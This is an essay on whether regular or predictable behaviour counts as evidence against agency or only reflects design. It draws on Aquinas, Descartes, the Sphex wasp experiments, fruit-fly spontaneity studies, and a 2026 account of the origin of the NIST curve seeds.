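# Does predictable behaviour show that a machine is not an agent, or only that it was designed?

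## The two questions and the terms they need

Many machines do the same thing every time the circumstances are the same, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what follows from that. For example, a drinks machine dispenses lemon tea whenever someone puts in the right coins and presses the button for it, as long as the machine has stock and electricity. People tend to say either that such a machine chooses nothing or that somebody built it that way.

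Both remarks sound right, and most people would happily make them in one breath. Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century and René Descartes in the seventeenth had much the same matter in view when they compared animals with clocks, and the two remarks now turn up in talk about trading programs and language models. But they answer different questions:

- (a) Is regularity evidence against agency? If a thing always does the same in the same circumstances, is that a reason to think that it does not act?
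- (b) If design explains the behaviour, is the behaviour still the system's own, or does it belong to whoever did the designing?

The difference hardly matters for the drinks machine, since nearly everyone would deny that it acts and would complain to the operator about bad tea. It matters more in other cases. The tides are predictable and no engineer designed them, so only (a) arises for them. A slot machine is designed just as the drinks machine is, but it pays out irregularly. A soldier who carries out an order exactly is plainly an agent, though the officer is responsible for much of what he does.

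"It only reflects its design" is ambiguous between the two questions. Someone who says it in reply to "it chooses nothing" may be objecting that the manufacturer wanted a dependable product and got one, so regular behaviour is to be expected whatever goes on inside the machine, and does not settle whether the machine is an agent. Or they may be agreeing, and adding that the machine contributes nothing and the behaviour is really the engineers'. A person can hold either view without the other.

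Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. The odds against agency after seeing regular behaviour equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a non-agent would behave so regularly to the chance that an agent would. Suppose that 99 in 100 non-agents behave regularly, but only 10 in 100 agents do when left to themselves. The ratio is then 9.9, and regularity is strong evidence against agency. Now suppose that a manufacturer tests and corrects its products until 99 in 100 behave regularly, whether or not they are agents. The ratio is then 1, and regularity leaves the odds unchanged. These figures are invented, and people dispute which case is closer to the truth for a given system. A ratio of 1 is not evidence for agency either, so a sceptic can remain as sceptical as before.

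Adrian Wyard's *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* treats the two questions as one. Wyard argues that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is fully deterministic because it is digital. He infers that anything it does can be traced afterwards to a source outside it, whether the programmer, a stimulus from the environment or both, and concludes that it has no capacity for agency. He is more cautious about robots whose intelligence depends on having a body and a place in the world. Deep Blue's determinism, meaning that each of its states fixes the next, bears on (a), but it can vary separately from the programmers' part in the computer's play, which bears on (b). If an engineer added a component that broke ties between equally good moves by physical chance, Deep Blue would no longer be deterministic, but its programmers would have as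 much to do with its chess as before.

Not everyone would accept this separation. Fabio Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, argues that people ascribe agency rather than discover it, and that when they do so they are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. If he is right, an answer to (b) may largely answer (a). But we can observe how regularly a thing behaves, not who should answer for it, so a follower of Tollon still has to explain why regularity bears on responsibility.

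### Regularity, determinism and predictability

A system shows *regularity* if it does the same thing whenever the relevant circumstances are the same. The definition depends heavily on which circumstances count as relevant. For the drinks machine, they include its stock, since an empty machine gives no tea, but not the colour of the customer's coat.

*Determinism* is the stronger idea that a system's state at one time, together with the laws or rules it follows, fixes everything it does next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it for the world as a whole, because something from outside can always disturb a smaller region. For example, light from Sirius that reaches someone's eye tonight was outside the solar system a month ago. A machine can still be called deterministic if its state, rules and inputs together fix what it does next. Course notes from Texas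 A&M University-Corpus Christi give the example of the Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, whose steps are purely mechanical whether or not the universe is deterministic. We can therefore address the question about machines without settling the physics first.

The encyclopedia article *Determinism and Indeterminism* describes the core of determinism as "unique evolution", meaning that a given state always has the same sequel. This is the same as regularity if "the circumstances" means the complete state of the system. But complete states may never recur. A deterministic machine with a running counter might not return to the same state in its working life, and might never show an observer the same behaviour twice.

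A system is *predictable* if somebody can tell in advance what it will do, which depends on what that person knows as well as on the system. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace linked predictability to determinism by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and so foresees everything. In 1982 Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two are different. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow so fast that no finite observer can keep predicting their behaviour accurately, even if the laws are deterministic, and parts of an undetermined world could still be highly predictable.

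A seeded random-number generator is an example of a determined process that can be unpredictable. The generator is a rule that turns each number into the next, and the seed is the number it starts from. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and keeps the remainder. From the seed 7, the first numbers it gives are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can work out the rest, but the sequence looks random to someone who doesn't. Real generators do this with far larger numbers.

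In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which many digital signatures rely. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency had supplied a long number with each curve without explaining where the numbers came from. Their origin remained unknown for a quarter of a century. The most popular explanation was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence about a pay rise. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, an AI company, found that they came from an ordinary generator seeded from the clock. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he rewrote the procedure himself to check the claim. The number behind the most familiar curve, P-256, is the 1,842nd candidate in a run that starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16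 August 1997.

The rule had fixed those candidates all along, and only people's knowledge changed in 2026. That knowledge is still incomplete, because the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid numbers as were published, and Valsorda could find no good explanation for the missing half. Someone who had the generator and the starting time in 1997 could have listed every candidate without knowing which ones would appear in the standard.

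Radioactive decay is the opposite case. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing about an atom fixes when it will decay; it only has a certain chance of decaying in a given time. Over a period in which that chance is one half, exactly two of four atoms will decay in only three trials out of eight. With a trillion atoms, the expected number is 500 billion, and the typical departure from it is about 500,000, or one part in a million. Repeated trials with fresh samples of that size will therefore give nearly the same result every time, even though each atom's decay is undetermined.

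So an observer who finds regular behaviour has not thereby found determinism, and one who finds a jumble has not ruled it out.

### Agency and ownership

*Agency* is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, as opposed to undergoing pushes and pulls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions at the start a broader sense in which anything that causes a change is an agent, such as acid acting on metal. That sense is too broad to help here. The narrower sense covers three grades of agency that should be kept separate.

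The lowest standard is goal-directed agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify, though they have no beliefs and no mental picture of the goal. Present machines do not, because the proposal also requires an agent to sustain itself through its own metabolism. The standard is therefore low only in the mental abilities it requires. There is also no agreement that these are the minimal conditions for agency. The programme of *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, IVADO's 2026 symposium on philosophy and AI, devoted its first session to what those conditions are.

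Deliberating agency adds beliefs, desires and *deliberate choice*, which means taking one of several options after weighing them. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" rules out cases like one from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. An onlooker might see no difference between this and a deliberate release, which is a reason to be careful about inferring agency, or its absence, from behaviour alone.

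Morally responsible agency is the most demanding grade of agency, since a system that has it can properly be praised and blamed. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) separates it from free will, for which he sets three conditions: the system acts on beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Responsibility also requires moral understanding, which he thinks animals arguably lack even when they make choices.

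If "It chooses nothing" is true of the drinks machine, the machine lacks deliberating agency. That doesn't settle whether it has the lowest grade of agency, because a bacterium can pursue a goal without weighing any options.

A system has *ownership* of behaviour that is rightly credited or charged to it, and not only to its maker or user. The idea goes back partly to Aristotle's account of behaviour as self-movement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* describes as movement with its source in the agent. Ownership can be shared. A shepherd gives the sheepdog credit for bringing in the flock, and the neighbours give the shepherd credit for training the dog. So showing that a designer answers for some behaviour does not by itself show that the system has no part in it. Ownership also requires less than moral responsibility, since we can credit the dog without supposing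 that it understands right and wrong.

### The argument from regularity

The case for "it chooses nothing", and for the stronger claim that people often draw from it, goes like this:

1. Whenever the relevant circumstances are the same, the system does the same thing.
2. So in those circumstances it could not do anything else.
3. Whatever chooses could, in the same circumstances, do something else.
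4. So the system does not choose.
5. Whatever never chooses is not an agent.
6. So the system is not an agent.

Many people stop at step 4. Some who want to resist even that step dispute step 1 by saying that the system in question is less regular than it looks. They treat variation as the sign of agency, and they do not challenge the rest of the argument as it applies to anything that really is regular.

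The move from step 1 to step 2 attracts more criticism. Always doing something does not imply being unable to do otherwise, since a person may order the same drink every evening because she likes it. The remark about design, taken as an objection, also applies to this move, because a maker's wish for a dependable product would explain the regularity without showing that the product cannot choose.

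List attacks the same step by distinguishing levels of description. A computer's complete state may allow only one next state, while a coarser description, in terms of its beliefs and goals, allows several. The toy generator illustrates this. If we call numbers under 8 "low" and the rest "high", the rule takes 7 to 6, which is low to low, and 1 to 8, which is low to high. "Low" can therefore be followed by either "low" or "high", even though the rule gives each number only one successor. List holds that the alternatives at the level of agency are the ones that matter for choice. On his view, step 2 may be true of the circuits but false of the agent.

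Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about step 3. Compatibilists hold that free choice can exist even if everything is determined, and incompatibilists deny this. Some compatibilists reject the step, while others accept its wording but interpret "could" in a sense that a determined agent can satisfy.

Step 5 fails if goal-directed agency can exist without choice. Someone who thinks it can could accept every step through step 4, for a bacterium or a machine, and still reject step 6.

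The claim that the behaviour really belongs to the designer rests on a separate argument and is not an objection to any of these steps. Wyard's reasoning contains that argument in outline: the source of the behaviour lies outside the system, and behaviour with an outside source is not the system's own. Someone who rejected every step of the argument from regularity, and accepted that a machine deliberates and chooses, would still have to decide whether the choices are the machine's or its maker's.

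## Animals compared with clocks, and the wasp that repeats its check

Around 1270 Thomas Aquinas wrote *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*. In his answer he pointed to both the regularity of animals' behaviour and the skill of their maker. Aquinas takes choice to mean preferring one thing to another, which requires at least two things the chooser could take. Anything whose nature settles a single outcome, which he calls "determinate to one", therefore has nothing to choose between.

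He thinks animals are in this position because of the kind of desire they have, which he calls the sensitive appetite. It follows directly on seeing, smelling or imagining something, and nature ties it to particular objects, so a hungry sheep that sees grass wants the grass. Humans have a will, which animals lack. The will also has a fixed object, since everyone wants what is good, but that object is so general that people have to settle which particular good to pursue. Someone who wants a pleasant evening, for example, has to choose between going to a concert and staying at home.

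Accepting some things and refusing others is not enough for choice. A sheep will eat one kind of grass and refuse another, which looks like preference. Aquinas compares this to fire, which goes up and not down without choosing to. Similarly, a drinks machine accepts some coins and rejects others.

Sextus Empiricus reports a harder case from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, in which a hound following a stag reaches a place where the road divides into three. The hound sniffs at two of the roads and finds no scent on either. It then runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way.

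Aquinas answers by comparing animals to an arrow, which flies straight at its target as if it could reason, though the reasoning is the archer's. Clocks and other machines show the same kind of order, which comes from the people who built them. Aquinas holds that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so a hound can behave cleverly because God arranged its nature well, without reasoning itself. As evidence, he says that animals that share one nature always act in the same way.

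### What the uniformity of a species can prove

This article contains both of the common remarks about machines. "Determinate to one" is a version of "it chooses nothing", and the arrow is a version of "somebody built it that way". Aquinas uses them together, but a person could accept either without the other. Someone who thought that nobody made the animals could still hold that their desires have only one possible outcome. And having a maker cannot be what deprives animals of choice, because Aquinas thinks that God made humans too and acts within their wills. In *De veritate*, a set of disputed questions from the 1250s, he says that God works in each thing according to its own manner of acting, so human minds still cause their own motions. The arrow therefore explains where a hound's cleverness comes from only if we already have grounds for thinking that the hound does not reason.

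Those grounds are supposed to come from the uniformity of the species, which Aquinas relied on more than once. In *De veritate* he writes that every swallow builds its nest in the same way. In "Against those who suppose Intellect and Sense to be the same", a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he offers the swallows' nests as proof that animals have no intellect.

Aquinas is describing agreement between many individuals, whereas regularity, as defined earlier, concerns the behaviour of a single system. If one man always walks to work by the river and his neighbour always goes by the road, each is regular but they do not agree.

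Agreement suggests a common cause, which could be a shared instinct or a shared good reason. Competent bookkeepers who add up the same column, for example, get the same total. There are many workable ways to build a nest, so if each swallow worked out its own design, we would expect some variety. The lack of it is some evidence that they don't. At the crossroads, however, only the third road is right, so hounds would all take it whether they reasoned perfectly or ran on a good instinct. Their uniformity is therefore no evidence either way in the case Aquinas used it to settle. The uniformity itself is also doubtful, since dogs, elephants and other animals that learn a great deal do not all behave alike.

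Aquinas had a stronger argument that does not rely on evidence from nests. In *De veritate* he grants that animals, unlike stones, move themselves and act on a kind of judgement about what to do. But a sheep that sees a wolf and judges that it should flee cannot ask whether that judgement is right. A person who feels the same fear can, because people can use reason to examine their own reasoning and can understand what an end is and what serves it. Aquinas concludes that the sheep is not the cause of its own decision, because God implanted its judgement and the sheep cannot review it.

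In the next article of the same work, *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, Aquinas grants animals what he calls a conditional freedom. An animal can do something if it judges that the thing is to be done, and can hold back if it does not. Some later compatibilists would say much the same about people, that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she judged differently. Aquinas doesn't think this is enough for free choice, because nature also fixes the animal's judgement. An animal always responds the same way to a thing presented in the same way, while a person can either accept or refuse it.

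That is very close to the argument from regularity. But Aquinas also notices that animals remember. An animal comes to treat a trainer who has beaten it as an enemy, and one who has fed it as a friend. The relevant circumstances must therefore include the animal's past. Otherwise, a trained dog would count as irregular merely because it had learned something.

Aquinas denies that animals choose, but in *De veritate* he ranks them above things moved only by an outside force, such as arrows, and above heavy bodies that fall by their own weight. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, a modern study of his psychology, argues that his account allows for nonrational counterparts of intention, deliberation and choice in animals. In present terms, he accepts that a sheep has goal-directed agency but denies that it makes deliberate choices. He would therefore reject step 5 of the argument from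 regularity, that whatever never chooses is not an agent.

### Descartes and the clock that tells the time better than we do

René Descartes also compared animals with clocks, but he was interested in the clock's accuracy. In a letter to the Marquess of Newcastle on 23 November 1646, which Jonathan Bennett translates in the *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he wrote that animals do many things better than we do. This did not surprise him, and he took it as evidence that they act mechanically, as a clock does when it tells the time better than we can by our own judgement. He thought that swallows arriving in spring work like clocks, and that honeybees do too.

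Descartes's argument treats an animal's skill at one task as evidence that it lacks reason. As Gary Hatfield explains in *Animals* (2008), Descartes regarded reason as a universal instrument, one that people can use in any kind of situation. If a bee built its honeycomb by reasoning, it could apply the same reason to other problems and should do reasonably well at them. But it builds superbly and does most other things badly or not at all. So its skill probably comes from something that serves for honeycombs and little else, such as the arrangement of its organs.

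Descartes therefore tests for general competence, and his evidence is that animals' competence is uneven. Aquinas had mentioned in *De veritate* that bees are skilled only at making honeycombs, as a further sign besides the uniformity of swallows. Descartes relies mostly on this narrowness and little on regularity. Suppose a night watchman has walked the same route at the same hours for twenty years. One night he finds a burst pipe, so he shuts off the water, moves the boxes out of the wet and rings a plumber. His regularity doesn't show that he lacks reason, because he can deal with things that were never part of his round. A creature that built honeycombs on some days and not on others, and could do nothing else, would be less regular than the watchman but would still fail Descartes's test.

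Descartes did use the clock to make a point about determinism in part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he says that the heart's motion follows from its structure, its heat and the nature of the blood as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. But he is describing human hearts as well as animal ones. In the letter to Newcastle, he also says that we often walk and eat without thinking about it, and that when we fall we throw our hands in front of our heads even if we had resolved not to. A clocklike performance may show that thought did not guide it, but it doesn't show whether the creature thinks about other things.

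Descartes therefore turned to language for evidence about the whole creature. In the letter, he claims that only words or other signs can show an observer that a body has a thinking soul, and only if they bear on the matter at hand and do not merely express a passion. A magpie can learn to greet its mistress, but if she has always given it a treat for doing so, the greeting only expresses its hope of food. Nor could missing organs explain why humans use language this way and animals do not. In the passage from the *Discourse* that opens Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*, he points out that magpies and parrots can pronounce words, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs.

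The test of generality is hard to apply because competence comes in degrees. Dogs manage more kinds of situation than bees do, people's abilities are also very uneven, and Descartes does not say how much breadth is enough. A narrow range may also have causes other than a lack of reason, since a bee has a tiny body, a short life and no use for most of what people do. Even if a creature clearly failed the test, that would count only against its having reason. A creature with a single goal and several ways of reaching it would still have goal-directed agency.

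Descartes hardly raises the question of ownership, though he believed that God had made the animals. Hatfield notes that Descartes refused to appeal to God's purposes in physics and hoped to show how animal bodies could form from moving particles of matter. On the usual reading he also denied that animals feel anything, although some scholars dispute this. His comparison depends on the wheels inside the clock, so it would still hold if there had never been a clockmaker. Aquinas's reply about the hound requires someone whose art the hound displays.

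Descartes also observes in the letter that dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement, but hardly ever bury it. He concludes that they act by instinct and without thinking. The evidence here is that they go through the motions whether or not the motions achieve anything, rather than that their behaviour is uniform or narrow. This kind of evidence became famous much later, in the case of a wasp.

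### The wasp at the burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides food for her young by paralysing a cricket with her sting and dragging it to a burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the entrance, leaves it there and checks the burrow again. If the experimenter moves it again, she may repeat the check.

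*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this experiment became a standard example in cognitive science. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described it in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He wrote that the wasp had once repeated the procedure forty times, always with the same result, and he compared her behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer's memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example in 1973 to illustrate an explanation that does not mention beliefs or desires. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is really mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the wasp to describe a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

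The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did the original experiment and published his results in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she was still persisting when he stopped. All the other wasps he tested in that colony were equally persistent. In a colony some distance away, however, a wasp seized her cricket by the antennae after two or three trials and took it straight in, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that repeated the check every time. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were the norm and the others a clever minority. In *More Hunting Wasps*, he describes repeating the experiment with a related wasp, *Tachytes*, which also persisted however many times he tried.

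George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but disagreed with him about instinct, repeated the test around 1900 on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On one day she went back into the burrow alone four times before taking the grasshopper down without a pause. The next day she again skipped the extra visit after they had moved the grasshopper four times, and on the last day she skipped it after seven moves. She could break the routine, but she showed no sign of doing so sooner with practice.

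Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. That book gives the Peckhams' result after Fabre's in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder for readers to check.

Later zoologists used better methods and found that the number of repeats varied a good deal. In 1941 Gerard Baerends reported that one species of caterpillar-hunting wasp would repeat its check up to twenty times before changing its behaviour. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure for the same species in 1959, but he never got more than three or four repeats from a close relative. A single wasp of another genus repeated the check fifteen times, then snatched the caterpillar before he could move it.

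Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic. She tested 31 wasps on a grid of sixteen positions around the burrow, at four distances of 2 to 8 centimetres in four directions. She put the prey on fifteen of the positions in random order, and then on the sixteenth, where the wasp herself had first left it. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow alone all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine, each pulling the prey in from a position other than her own. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four repeated the visit throughout and five broke the routine.

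The story is partly true. About two in five of Brockmann's wasps never broke the routine, although they were tested over fifteen trials, far fewer than forty. The record does not support the claim that digger wasps in general will go on for ever. Keijzer calls the popular version misleadingly one-sided, and notes that none of the scientists who studied the matter over the last hundred years would have called wasp behaviour either completely fixed or completely variable. Some teaching material, such as NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps, still describes their behaviour as highly rigid and presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration.

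Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story lasted. The first is that it suits people with opposite theories. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, could use the wasp to show how far instinct falls short of the human mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use her to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. The second is that the wasp may stop looking like an agent because the experimenter can make her repeat herself at will. In a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. Applying this to the wasp is only a hypothesis, since the experiment did not involve wasps. But if it is right, the story convinces people partly because of the experimenter's control and not because of anything about the wasp.

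### Repeating an act and failing to adjust

People who cite the wasp tend to confuse regularity with inflexibility. An animal is regular if it does the same thing again when the circumstances are the same, and inflexible if it does the same thing even when they have changed in a way that matters to its goal.

Repetition by itself is poor evidence against agency. If a method worked yesterday and nothing has changed, an agent has every reason to use it again today. Agents and non-agents are both likely to repeat a method that works, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is near 1. Failing to adjust is better evidence, because non-agents are much more likely than agents to persist with a method that has plainly stopped working. Pursuing a goal means, at least in part, changing what one does when the usual method stops serving that goal. If a creature carries on regardless, its act is probably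 controlled by a trigger rather than by the goal.

It is hard to say which kind of behaviour the cricket test reveals. Suppose a wasp goes down into her burrow for the fortieth time. We could say she has met the same situation forty times, with her prey at the entrance and the burrow unchecked since she last left it, and has done the same thing each time. Or we could say her situation has changed, because she has now found the burrow in order thirty-nine times in a row, and she fails to take this into account. The choice between these descriptions depends on whether the earlier visits are relevant, which depends on what the visits are for.

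The zoologists suggest several reasons why another visit to the burrow may be worth making. Parasites are common nearby, and one could slip in while the wasp is fetching her prey, so an earlier inspection might no longer be reliable. Teschner saw that some wasps also use the visit to turn round. They go in head first, turn inside and come out facing the prey, ready to grip it. For these wasps the visit is part of pulling the prey in, and they would have to learn a new movement to do without it. He pointed out that Fabre's reports don't make clear whether the wasps Fabre watched turned in this way. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position and re-entering was almost certainly an adaptation to the danger of prey getting stuck, which can easily happen if the wasp pulls it into the nest backwards. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes out.

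These explanations remove the impression that the wasp's repetition is obviously stupid, which made the story seem to prove so much. They do not show that she understands why she goes back in. Natural selection could produce a dependable habit of checking whether or not she is an agent, just as a manufacturer's testing could produce a dependable machine.

Part of the wasp's behaviour in the test is flexible. Brockmann put the prey in fifteen different places, and twelve wasps found it and brought it back from every one, which took different movements each time. When the prey was where the wasp had left it, she always took it in. A chain of movements, each simply setting off the next, could not have done this. Even the most persistent wasps adjusted everything except the visit to where the prey was.

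A better test is to change something that bears directly on the purpose of an act and see whether the act changes. In another experiment, Fabre interrupted a Languedocian *Sphex* as she was sealing her finished burrow, opened it, and took out the prey with her egg on it. When he let her back, she went in for a few moments, came out and sealed the empty chamber as carefully as before. He looked again after nearly a week, in case she was saving the burrow for later use, and it was still sealed and empty. This is much better evidence of rigidity than forty trips to fetch a cricket, because sealing a burrow protects the egg and its food, both were gone, and she had a chance to find this out when she went inside.

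Baerends got the opposite result from a similar test. His wasps looked after several nests at once and visited each without prey before restocking it. He gave them plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted the amount of food they brought to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left, and one visit could affect what they did for the rest of that day and even the next. Yet the same species would repeat the visit with the caterpillar up to twenty times. So a wasp that adjusts how much food it brings can still follow a rigid routine for getting the food into the nest.

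One of Teschner's wasps adjusted her behaviour even at the burrow entrance. She had dug on a steep slope, and the caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned round to grip it. After this had happened six times, she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. The slope caused much the same problem as Fabre's trick, and she solved it with a new movement.

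Both results need careful interpretation. A creature may fail to adjust because it cannot detect the change, or because its body cannot do what the change requires, and neither is a failure to pursue the goal. A creature that fails to adjust in one task may still adjust in others. People sometimes drive to their old house after moving, and we do not conclude that they have no goals.

### If the wasp were as rigid as the story says

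Suppose, though, that every digger wasp behaved like Fabre's most stubborn colony and went back into her burrow for as long as anyone kept moving her prey. We would then have good reason to deny that she chooses to check the burrow after weighing that against pulling the prey straight in. If she were weighing the two, she would presumably stop checking at some point, as the trips took more and more effort and the burrow stayed the same. Our conclusion would rest on her failure to adjust. Doing the same thing in the same circumstances would add little evidence, since a wasp that weighed her options well could be just as regular.

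Even if the wasp's repeated check were rigid, she could still have goals, because she would still find a displaced cricket and bring it back from wherever it was. The rest of her behaviour might not be rigid, and her hunting, digging and choice of site would each need a separate test.

The inference to human beings is weaker still. The fear Dennett described starts from the thought that a fixed mechanism drives the wasp, and that the human brain is also a mechanism, though a more complicated one. But the wasp is disturbing because she carries on when it is pointless, and a mechanism need not do that. A simple device could count its visits to the burrow and skip the next one after four. It would be as mechanical as a device that never stopped, and it would escape Fabre's trick. So if people are mechanisms that adjust to a very wide range of changes, they share the wasp's mechanical nature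 but not the fault that made her seem mindless. For the same reason, the Peckhams' wasp showed some flexibility by breaking her routine, but did not show that she was anything other than a mechanism.

Perfect rigidity would also not show whose behaviour it was, because a wasp that went back into its burrow forty times would act the same way whether God had designed its instincts or they had evolved. Fabre held that God had made each species and its instincts, so he saw the wasp's routine as God's work, much as Aquinas attributed an arrow's straight flight to the archer. The Peckhams were Darwinians and thought that the wasp's instincts had evolved, in which case there is no designer to credit with the routine.

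## The fruit fly and the cheating robot: does irregular behaviour show agency?

Even if the argument from regularity is sound, it does not support counting irregular behaviour as evidence of agency. It would show that no agent is perfectly regular, but things that are not agents could be irregular too. A creature that does different things in the same circumstances looks as though it is choosing between them, but a roulette ball also lands in different pockets however evenly the croupier spins the wheel, and nobody thinks that the ball chooses.

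Irregular behaviour might still be evidence of agency if it comes from inside a creature and benefits the creature. Fruit flies are a good test because an experimenter can keep almost everything around a fly constant and see whether its behaviour varies anyway.

### Flies in an empty drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued female fruit flies to hooks and hung each one in the middle of a lit drum. A meter measured the force with which the fly tried to turn left or right. A free fruit fly flies fairly straight between very fast turns. On the hook, each attempted turn appears as a spike in the force. The researchers recorded each fly for 30 minutes and measured the intervals between spikes.

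Thirteen flies saw only a blank white drum, which stayed still whatever they did. Nothing they saw could prompt a turn or show them that they had made one. Another thirteen could rotate the drum by trying to turn, and it carried a black stripe they could steer by. The last thirteen could also rotate the drum, but it had a uniform pattern of dashes with no landmark. Even the flies in the blank drum kept turning, at very irregular intervals.

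One explanation, which the team calls the "robot-hypothesis", is that a fly's brain turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules and that random noise makes the outputs vary. The researchers therefore compared the intervals between the flies' turns with several kinds of noise. In the simplest kind, a turn is equally likely at every moment, regardless of earlier turns, like a click from a Geiger counter near a steady source. The flies fitted this pattern badly because too many of their intervals were long.

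Noise whose average rate drifts at random can also produce long gaps, so the team looked at the order of the gaps. If a fly's gaps in seconds are 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9, for example, shuffling them might give 1, 9, 9, 1, 9 and 1, which keeps the gaps but breaks up the runs. If the order carries no information, shuffling should hardly affect a measure of the sequence's structure. Shuffling significantly changed this measure for the flies' records, but not for computer-generated noise with a drifting rate. The timing of a fly's turns therefore depended partly on when it had turned before.

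Finally, the researchers fitted mathematical models to part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which an effect need not be proportional to its cause, forecast the turning force better than linear ones. In a computer simulation, nonlinear parts produced this result only when they also ran unstably. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a small number of unstable processes that start turns without prompting. They describe it as largely deterministic, but it is unpredictable because a tiny difference in its state soon leads to different behaviour.

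The blank drum is strong evidence that the turns began inside the fly. The evidence against noise is less direct, because random disturbances in the fly's nerves would also be internal, and the researchers could rule them out only with statistics. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses the recordings with other measures and also finds little randomness. This checks the calculations but doesn't test whether new flies would behave the same way.

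The initiator may also matter less outside a blank drum. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single feature of what a free-flying fly sees could explain 93% of its turning decisions. A fly may well respond to its surroundings when there is something to see and turn spontaneously when there isn't, but then spontaneous turns would be a small part of ordinary flight.

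*Predictable or Not?* quotes the biologist Seymour Benzer, who put flies in a tube with a light at one end and noticed that not all of them ran towards it. When he separated the runners from the rest and tested both groups again, the same percentage of each group ran. Suppose 70 flies in 100 run. If each fly had a fixed preference, all 70 would run again and none of the other 30 would. If each had a 70% chance of running on any trial, we would expect 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 to run, which matches the pattern Benzer described. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) tested flies in a maze where about 70% chose the bright arm, and concluded that the flies' choices combine spontaneity with stable individual character.

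Maye and colleagues say the initiator refutes behavioural determinism, the idea that an animal's surroundings fix what it does. But the fly's surroundings and the exact state of its brain might still together fix every turn. So the fly is clearly irregular only if the relevant circumstances exclude the finer details of its brain state.

A thing's behaviour can also vary for internal reasons without the thing being an agent. A double pendulum, which is one rod hung from the end of another, swings unpredictably after a single push because its own motion is unstable. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explore under purely deterministic rules but vary their behaviour in ways an observer cannot trace to a source.

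### What a fly gains by being unpredictable

Unlike the pendulum, the fly has something to gain from behaving irregularly. Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, argues that animals evolved to be unpredictable to competitors, prey and predators, and to find resources that a fixed routine would miss. They can still use tried and tested behaviour where the world is reliable. Brembs, who also worked on the flight experiment, wants to replace the metaphysical idea of free will with this biological one.

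Unpredictable turns can make a fly harder to intercept. A male house fly chasing a female follows her turns with a lag of only about 30 milliseconds, so he could cut her off if he could predict them. Mixing short flights with occasional very long ones is also a good way to search for food that is thinly and randomly scattered. The fruit flies' long gaps between turns resemble this pattern.

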